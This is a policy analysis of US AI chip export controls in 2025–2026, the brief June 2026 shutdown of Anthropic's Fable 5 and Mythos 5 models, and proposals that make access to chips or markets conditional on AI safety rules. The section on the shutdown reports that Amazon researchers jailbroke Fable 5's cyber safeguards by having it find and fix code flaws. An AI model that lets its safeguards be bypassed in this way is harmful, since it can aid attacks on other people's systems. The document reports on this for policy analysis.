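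A few days before the repeal, Carnegie warned that separate deals would overload the officials negotiating them. The Microsoft–G42 deal alone had taken months, and the Biden administration had failed to reach a wider agreement with the UAE. Six months passed between Trump's visit and the approvals for G42 and Humain, which fits the warning. Carnegie also urged the United States to require the Gulf states, in return for chips, to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. The UAE's public promises were mostly about protecting American technology and investing in the United States.

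### The worldwide licensing plan and sales to China

In March 2026, news reports described a draft plan to require licences for AI chips worldwide, with tougher conditions for larger orders. Governments whose companies wanted the largest clusters would have had to give security assurances or invest in American AI. The plan would have turned the terms of the Gulf deals into a general policy, and it resembled an option Carnegie had criticised in 2025. If every country needs a deal at once, American officials have to choose between rushing the talks and holding up exports.

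The administration did not adopt worldwide licensing, and it was also trying to increase AI exports. For 90 days from 1 April, the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, invited groups of companies to propose complete AI export packages, which could include chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. The government would promote the chosen packages to allies and partners.

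Meanwhile, in a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China, and began to consider applications case by case if the exporter met set conditions. The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100, so it would have counted towards the caps that the United States had proposed for Poland and India a year earlier in the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies could now seek these chips, although their government had not promised to align its policies with those of the United States. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they could get chips without such a promise, which weakens the leverage of any later offer.

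### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group, begun in Washington in December 2025, that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists the group's founders as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the UAE, Britain and Australia. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD had guest status. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories and describes the group's aim as building a coalition to compete with China.

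The group's purpose is partly commercial. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that the United States had to ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". The *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity, a principle that gives developers nothing specific to do.

In November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes its aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories will set up five working groups but did not agree to any immediate trade restrictions, according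 to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Half of the signatories had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, including India and Israel, which had complained about it. No EU country signed. The Netherlands was then fighting the MATCH Act, although that dispute may be unrelated to its absence.

Promising to cooperate in working groups requires little of a government, so the signatures show less commitment than G42's removal of Huawei equipment. Joining an American-led group can still draw political opposition. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported mass protests in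 the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

### The licence rule of November 2026

In the same week, the Commerce Department published its new chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a presidential order now requires. It took effect on 19 November and made three main changes:

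- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.
- Data centres anywhere need a licence if they use such chips to supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries in the barred group.
- Chip designers in countries that face licence requirements have fewer ways to get advanced chips made without American approval.

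The data-centre requirement closes a gap that had worried officials since 2023. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, or risk losing future supplies. They must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

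A company based in the United States or with an American parent can still send chips to its own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sales. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could. The Diffusion Rule had also relied on American cloud companies to control access to chips, but set generous limits for local companies that won approval.

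The new rule puts more weight on threats, so it raises L in the joining calculation, whereas the Diffusion Rule tried to raise B. The bureau said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their status in American export controls or blacklist companies. These measures combine buyer-side and supplier-side leverage, and Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that the combination will be stronger than either alone. The rule's summary contains no equivalent of the doubled allowance.

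Singapore came under the licence requirement within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration. Its government was reviewing the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restored the older licence requirements for countries such as those in the Gulf. Signing therefore did not free the UAE or Qatar from licensing either. If signing brings no better access, other governments have less reason to sign the next declaration.

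The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the Commerce Department announced the repeal. According to an accompanying statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

### What buyers had to promise

| Measure | Protection against theft and diversion | Investment in the United States | Political alignment | Safe AI development |
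|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes, from operators and governments | No | Yes, on export controls and clean energy | No |
| UAE agreement, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on national security rules | No |
| Licensing plan, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, for some of the largest orders | Not reported | Not reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes, through cooperation | No | Yes, with an American-led group | No binding duty |
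| Chip rule, November 2026 | Yes | No | Pressure on governments to stop evasion | No |

Some of these conditions would still have made AI safer. Protecting a model's weights matters for safety because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons. The Diffusion Rule was also meant to slow the worldwide spread of weights and the largest clusters, in the hope of giving people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. But a developer could have met every security duty in the rule without testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting an accident.

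Security rules are also easier to enforce through export conditions than safety rules. An official can count chips, inspect a building and check who owns a company. To judge whether a developer has trained a model safely, officials need access to the model and staff who can evaluate it, and even the EU's AI Office is still building up this capacity.

The Diffusion Rule would also have been a poor way to spread safety rules because it put its strictest conditions on the wrong countries. Most of its limits applied to countries that it was designed to keep about a year behind the frontier. Developers in the 18 favoured countries could buy as many chips as they could afford, and the United States asked them for no safety commitments in return.

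## The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models

The chip rules restrict the hardware needed to build and run AI. In June 2026 the United States also restricted who could use two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic promised to work more closely with the American government.

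Allied governments got no warning and could not have kept their access by agreeing to any conditions. They complained, asked for access and talked about building their own AI, though the largest spending plans discussed for that were made before the order.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and released it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

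The dates and times below (Washington time) come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that its researchers have bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards |
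| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
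| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain its models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But his letter required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries.

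The immediate cause of the order was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune (2026)). A source close to the company denied this and said officials had given no details in their first call (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

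Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, could spot the same flaws. If so, blocking Fable 5 denied China little it didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts also doubted the government's case. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the response went far beyond what the report showed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

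The government never published its full reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that officials had assessed the risks themselves, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from particular countries, not all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had long not counted using software over the internet as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. If the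 customer won, the United States might need a new law before it could repeat the threat.

### What Anthropic promised

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, but kept the power to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

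Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

Anthropic described its side in more detail, saying it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It would also tell the government about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

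Testing before release and reporting serious problems are typical parts of a binding safety requirement. Export controls therefore gave the government leverage to obtain safety commitments, but from an American company. Anthropic faced a very large loss (L in the joining calculation) because it could not sell its best models even in the United States and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new models.

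These commitments were still much weaker than a safety law. They applied to one company, most of their terms were vague, and the official who had accepted them could decide whether the company was keeping them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, compares the settlement to a ceasefire. No foreign government had to adopt a rule, and none gained a say in the testing.

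How much the allies' complaints contributed to the lifting of the controls is unclear. Amodei met President Trump at the G7 summit in mid-June, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a security threat (The Next Web (2026)). Lutnick's reported reasons for lifting them concerned Anthropic's conduct and the risk of diversion.

The allies also waited longer for Mythos 5, the stronger model. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had used Anthropic's Mythos technology to look for weaknesses in their systems. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations and was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

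### How allied governments responded

Allied leaders mostly accepted that the models could be dangerous. The European Commission acknowledged serious cybersecurity concerns (Kroet), but its spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (Techzine). French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition of the risks but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026).

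Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong yet, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". He likened reliance on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

Some politicians blamed their own countries' safety policies. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. That is one politician's view, but it points to a risk in restricting access to spread safety rules. A country that fears being cut off may loosen its own rules to help local developers catch up.

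Other leaders tried to regain access. At the G7 summit, officials and Lutnick discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. One diplomat said these could be countries or companies (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). This was the closest the allies came to discussing terms, but the diplomats did not say what a partner would have to do in return. At the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. Meeting those standards could have been one condition for access.

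### Spending plans before and after the order

The order gave politicians a striking example of the danger of relying on American AI, but several governments were already trying to reduce that reliance.

| Plan | Date | Status in June 2026 | Response to the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technological sovereignty package | 3 June | Proposal targeting €422 billion of investment over ten years, with the financing unsettled | No |
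| Canada's AI strategy, including a national supercomputer | 4 June | Launched, at $2.3 billion | No |
| More French funding for French AI | 17 June | Promise by Macron at the G7 summit | Yes, at least partly |
| Indian fund for domestic AI | June | Proposal for $5 billion | Apparently |
| British frontier model led by the company Cosine | June | Cosine was seeking support from BT, HSBC and BAE | Unclear |

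Before the order, Germany, France and the Netherlands had also moved some public-sector systems away from Microsoft. Brookings (2026) counted 46 countries investing public money in 135 domestic AI projects in 2026, which suggests that the order strengthened an existing trend. Few governments could have changed a budget or a large contract by July, so early reactions to the order are better evidence of what governments wanted than of what they would pay for.

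Countries that want domestic AI may not be able to afford it. The EU package would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

The Canadian company Cohere promoted its models, which customers can run themselves, as an alternative to Anthropic's (The Logic). The Peak suggested that the shutdown could push more users towards freely downloadable Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. These are somewhat less capable than the best American models, but no government can switch off a copy that a company already has. Moving to the Chinese models would weaken American leverage faster than building a European rival to Anthropic would.

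### Did the shutdown prove that the leverage is strong?

The allies' alarm may also be evidence that they need American models and would accept conditions to keep using them. The EU buys more than 80% of its technology from outside the bloc, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Models from France's Mistral, the EU's strongest developer, trail the best American ones.

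Geist (2026) argues in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that Canada cannot outspend or outbuild the American companies and should use trade talks to secure access. Under this proposal, Canadian firms would have to meet the same security requirements as American ones and could not be excluded because of their nationality. If Washington refused, Geist would have Canada ask for a place ahead of other allies. Some European researchers also prefer contracts and trade policy to an expensive race (The Decoder). These views suggest that some allies could agree to meet a standard in return for access, at least if it applied equally to American companies.

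But the shutdown did not test such an offer, because in June there was no rule for a foreign government to accept. The order treated British and Japanese citizens like other foreigners, even though both countries belonged to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

The joining calculation in its simple form assumes that a country that joins is safe from exclusion. Suppose that s is the chance that it follows the rules and loses access anyway. Joining then pays if

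(p − s)·L + B > C + G

In the first invented example, L is 10, the left side is 9 and the right side is 7. If s rises from zero to 0.2, the left side falls to 7 and the country gains nothing by joining. The June order probably made the American threat more credible, which raises p, but it also gave allies a reason to raise their estimate of s. If a supplier is as likely to cut off a cooperative country as an uncooperative one, the threat gives no country a reason to cooperate, however large L is.

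The shutdown is also weak evidence of the size of L. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more to organisations that used it to defend their networks. Most of the alarm was about what a longer cut-off might do once hospitals, banks and armies had built their systems around a single American model.

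Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, expects that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. This matches Clayton and colleagues' prediction that countries prepare for a cut-off they can foresee. Acting alone could also undermine the administration's programme to sell complete AI packages abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden removal of foreign access showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers.

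A legal assurance like the one Geist wants would lower s, because a country that met the requirements would have some protection against another sudden order. Lutnick's letter of 30 June did not give Anthropic that protection, because he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement not only if the company broke its promises but also if circumstances changed.

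## Proposals to make chips and markets conditional on AI safety rules

In June 2026 allied governments could not regain access to Anthropic's models by adopting a safety rule, because the United States was not asking for one. Researchers have designed several schemes that would make access to chips, AI services or goods made with AI conditional on rules for developers, and Amodei proposed another that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. None has yet been put into practice.

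| Proposal | What members must do | What members gain | What outsiders lose | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | License frontier developers and data centres to a common standard | Trade in AI products and help with monitoring | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chips | An international body that certifies countries |
| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous models from outsiders | Chips, plus aid such as cheap access to models | Chips and large-scale cloud computing | International experts, other members and, informally, powerful states |
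| Secure Chips Agreement | Follow international safeguards and track chips | The newest AI chips in large numbers | Those chips | An international AI agency |
| Border checks on AI services | Demand proof that AI services meet safety standards | Access to the largest markets | Customers there for uncertified services | Not settled |
| Coalition of democracies | Test models, protect civil liberties and deny chips to adversaries | Shared chips, chipmaking equipment and defence | All of these | Not settled |
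| US–Chinese agreement | Stop training above a fixed limit | Chips, under monitoring | Chips and chipmaking tools | A technical body under a council of two states |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that governments create an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would work with national regulators to write minimum standards, and would certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would need to have the standards in its own law and officials who could enforce them.

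Members would enforce the certificate through their own trade laws, admitting an AI product only if all the AI in its supply chain came from certified countries. Even a car part could fail the test if an engineer had designed it with a model trained in an uncertified country.

The rule's broad reach makes it hard to enforce. A finished part carries no trace of the model that helped design it, and members of the ozone treaty gave up a similar ban on electronics for that reason. Trager and colleagues point to audits that follow a product through its supply chain, as in certified timber, and to ways of marking digital files. These methods would work better for software, where a seller can show which model the product runs on, than for physical parts such as brake pads.

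The model for the scheme is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it can't ban airlines from flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of the international standards. China and the EU have related policies, so a government that wants its airlines to serve the biggest markets has good reason to bring its supervision up to those standards.

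Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they acknowledge that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Both bodies have got governments to change their laws, which is also what market access is meant to do.

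Certifying countries also keeps foreign inspectors away from the leading developers, because a national regulator would examine the company and the IAIO would examine the regulator. This matters because states with advanced AI industries fear that an international body would leak their companies' methods to rivals. But the IAIO may then know too little to write good standards. To set a computing threshold, for example, it needs to know how much a developer can now achieve with a given amount of computation, which companies like to keep secret. A government could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other members may not trust the number.

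In a stronger version, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law bans trade with uncertified countries. Normally each member would like the others to bear the cost of excluding a country. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so exclusion happens unless governments agree to stop it. This raises p, the chance of exclusion in the joining calculation. The rule also makes the scheme harder to start, and if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

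### A chip importer applies for a certificate

A hypothetical mid-sized country has no frontier developer. It wants 20,000 AI chips for a national data centre, and its companies sell hospital software abroad. Trager and colleagues sketch the standards below as an example.

1. The government works out whom the standards cover. They require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Nobody in this country trains such models, so only the new data centre needs a licence.
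2. Parliament passes a licensing law with penalties. The data centre has to account for every chip it buys, protect customers' models against theft, report large training runs and turn away unlicensed developers.
3. The government decides who will do the monitoring. It can build its own agency or ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. Either way, only the country itself can punish a company.
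4. The IAIO checks the law and the government's ability to enforce it. If it finds gaps, it can send experts to help close them.
5. The country gets its certificate, and members admit its hospital software. One company has built its product on a free model from an uncertified country, so it has to switch to another model first.
6. The country applies for its chips. A certificate makes it eligible, but supplier governments can still refuse for other reasons.
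7. Under the stronger version, the country also has to ban AI products from uncertified countries at home.

Whether this is worth the trouble depends on the numbers. The ones here are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss if members bar its software | 60 |
| Loss if it gets no advanced chips | 40 |
| Help it receives from the IAIO (B) | 5 |
| Monitoring by the IAIO | 10 |
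| Licences and reports | 15 |
| Replacing uncertified models | 30 |
| Gain from staying free of the rules (G) | 10 |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that members carry out their threat. If they threaten only to bar the country's software, joining is worth 0.9 × 60 + 5 = 59. Joining costs 55 in compliance and 10 in lost gain, or 65 in total, so the country stays out. If members also threaten to withhold chips, the value of joining rises to 0.9 × 100 + 5 = 95, and the country joins.

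That decision could change if the country had to run its own monitoring agency at a cost of 40 instead of 10. The right-hand side would then also reach 95, and joining would gain the country nothing. Access to the monitoring service can therefore determine whether smaller states take part.

The discretion that suppliers keep in step 6 is realistic, but it also weakens the offer. If there is a 75% chance that they refuse chips even to a certified country, the threat to withhold chips is worth only (0.9 − 0.75) × 40 = 6, and the total falls back to 54 + 6 + 5 = 65. Trager and colleagues made certification necessary but not sufficient for chip exports because governments already restrict those exports for reasons unrelated to safety.

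### Withholding the newest chips

Two other proposals centre on chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, which offered help with civilian nuclear power as part of an effort to control nuclear weapons. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stopping outsiders from undermining either promise. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

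O'Keefe wants members to test frontier models for specific dangerous abilities before release, and to leave models without those abilities to national policy. These narrow rules would keep C, the cost of compliance, low for most countries and companies.

Sharing the benefits raises B. O'Keefe lists cheap access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members, but a state that receives chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model over the internet avoids this problem because the supplier can switch it off, but for the same reason few governments would regard it as a secure benefit after June 2026.

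Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the division of labour in nuclear trade. An international AI agency would write safeguards and check that countries follow them. Under the separate chips agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of state-of-the-art chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could buy them again.

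Belfield gives several reasons why chips suit this purpose:

- Chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country can't stockpile enough of them to ignore a ban for long.
- The most advanced AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the ban would leave ordinary electronics alone.
- Many steps in making them depend on between one and three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

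The agreement would start with record-keeping. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a first register of who owns the chips. Random audits would come next, followed by features built into the chips, such as a way to confirm their location or a limit on how many of them a buyer can connect. In the last phase, members would begin to withhold chips from countries that ignore the safeguards, since by then they would have a fair idea of whether they could enforce a refusal.

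Belfield expects governments to support this largely out of self-interest. A country with strict rules won't want to send chips to a "compute haven" that attracts developers by having no rules, much as tax havens attract profits. This is also the main reason to certify a country like the imagined importer. That country trains no dangerous models today, but without a licensing law, a developer could train one in its data centre.

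All this depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of new chips. Belfield states that assumption and says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms removed the need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 27,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in three years. Developers at the frontier would still want more chips than ever, so a ban would keep a country from taking the lead, but not from reaching today's abilities, including the dangerous ones.

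### Turning back uncertified AI services

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) conclude in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that governments should rely more on their power as buyers. They call export controls "structurally transient" for the reason just given, and add that anyone can already download capable models.

Their argument starts from the cost of checking AI's work. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, work more and more cheaply, but people who can tell whether the work is right remain scarce. A company that skips the checks keeps the savings and leaves other people with much of the risk. Competing governments face the same temptation, because a country that checks carefully may fall behind one that doesn't.

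Catalini and colleagues want democracies to make access to their markets depend on "verifiable safety standards" and to use "digital border measures" against uncertified services. Sellers would then compete on how well they can prove that their systems are safe. To keep that proof cheap, they propose records that show which version of a model ran and what it did, and that the seller can't alter afterwards. Customs authorities or customers could check these records automatically without trusting the seller's government.

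Such records can prove that a company used the model it claimed to use, but somebody still has to test that model and decide whether it is safe. Catalini and colleagues don't say who would issue the certificates. A border rule would also stop commercial services more easily than downloaded copies. A foreign company that wants paying customers in Europe or America would have to comply, but the rule wouldn't affect a criminal who had downloaded a model. The rule would still be useful, since the most capable models mostly reach users as paid services.

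This pressure falls on different people than a chip ban does. A Chinese or American developer with customers in many countries could not ignore it, but the imagined importer could, because it has no AI agents to sell.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's plan combines supply, market and military incentives. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate the testing of models, speed up the spread of useful products such as AI-designed drugs, and defend one another with AI and against it. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

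The coalition would recruit by steadily increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion. It would begin with democracies that already agree, then admit less natural partners that are "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he expects the coalition to contain and outcompete the regimes that stay outside.

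Of the plans that rely on chips, this one offers members the most, because it adds defence to trade. Small states near a hostile power might value defence more than chips. The plan also requires more from members. A government willing to test AI models may be reluctant to let other states judge its surveillance practices, and each extra requirement raises C in the calculation of whether to join.

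The plan has no equivalent of the IAIO. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not say who would decide whether a candidate meets the standards or a member has stopped meeting them. In practice the United States would probably decide, since so much of the supply chain depends on its technology. Allies that had just lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight might want written rules on who decides.

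### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think rules for testing or licensing are not enough. They fear developers will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft would stop AI from advancing, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

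Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Trager and colleagues used 10²⁴ as an example of where licensing might begin, so this scheme would forbid models that theirs would license. Some well-known models of 2025 already exceeded the limit, which is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could let developers reach the same abilities with less computation.

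The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which could later admit others. Every positive decision would need both countries' agreement, and either could veto the technical body that runs the agreement. Each would also use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency, which is the main attraction for two rivals.

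Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, provided that every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) was in a monitored facility. Chipmaking tools would be harder to get, even for members, because a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

Countries that stayed outside would face much harsher treatment:

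- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the tools to make them.
- They would also need permission to sell them other fairly modern chips.
- Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries under monitoring, but members could end that too.
- The agreement would encourage members to spy on outsiders' AI activities.
- If an outsider seemed to be pursuing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or destroy them by military force.

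The last provision applies to members as well, and Scher and colleagues justify it as self-defence because they believe superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but an outsider would have made no such promise and might well fight back. For a government that doubts the danger, this is an ultimatum from the two strongest powers rather than a condition on trade.

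Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI by signing. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency between the two countries. The draft is still a useful comparison because it shows how much pressure a very demanding rule would need. Any ambitious AI power would have to give up a great deal under a ban on frontier training, and even the threat of losing all chip imports may not be enough to make it accept one.

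### The rule that America does not yet have

Most of these schemes depend on American leverage, because the United States designs the leading chips and hosts the leading developers. But no federal law requires those developers to test their models, accept audits or report accidents. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment by a Harvard law student on O'Keefe's proposal, describes American policy as relying heavily on companies to regulate themselves.

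Three states have passed laws instead. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe them.

| State law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
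| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits, so its law is the closest American equivalent to the checks an international certificate would need.

State laws are a poor basis for recruiting other countries. Federal officials issue the licences for chip exports, and they can't easily ask Brazil or India to match a rule that Congress has not adopted. A foreign government would also have to choose between state deadlines for reporting a serious incident, since California allows five times as long as New York.

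The gap would be most embarrassing under the IAIO, because the United States has no national licensing of frontier models and so would not qualify for a certificate under the example standards. Members would have to either refuse American AI products or exempt the most important country in the scheme. Exemptions can cause a lot of resentment, as the nuclear suppliers' exception for India did. The EU would come closer to qualifying because it has a binding law and a regulator, but its AI Act does not require a licence before training. Any first version of the scheme would probably need a lower standard than Trager and colleagues had in mind.

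Amodei supported the three state laws but now thinks they are too weak. In the June essay he argued for a federal law modelled on aviation safety. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report incidents promptly.

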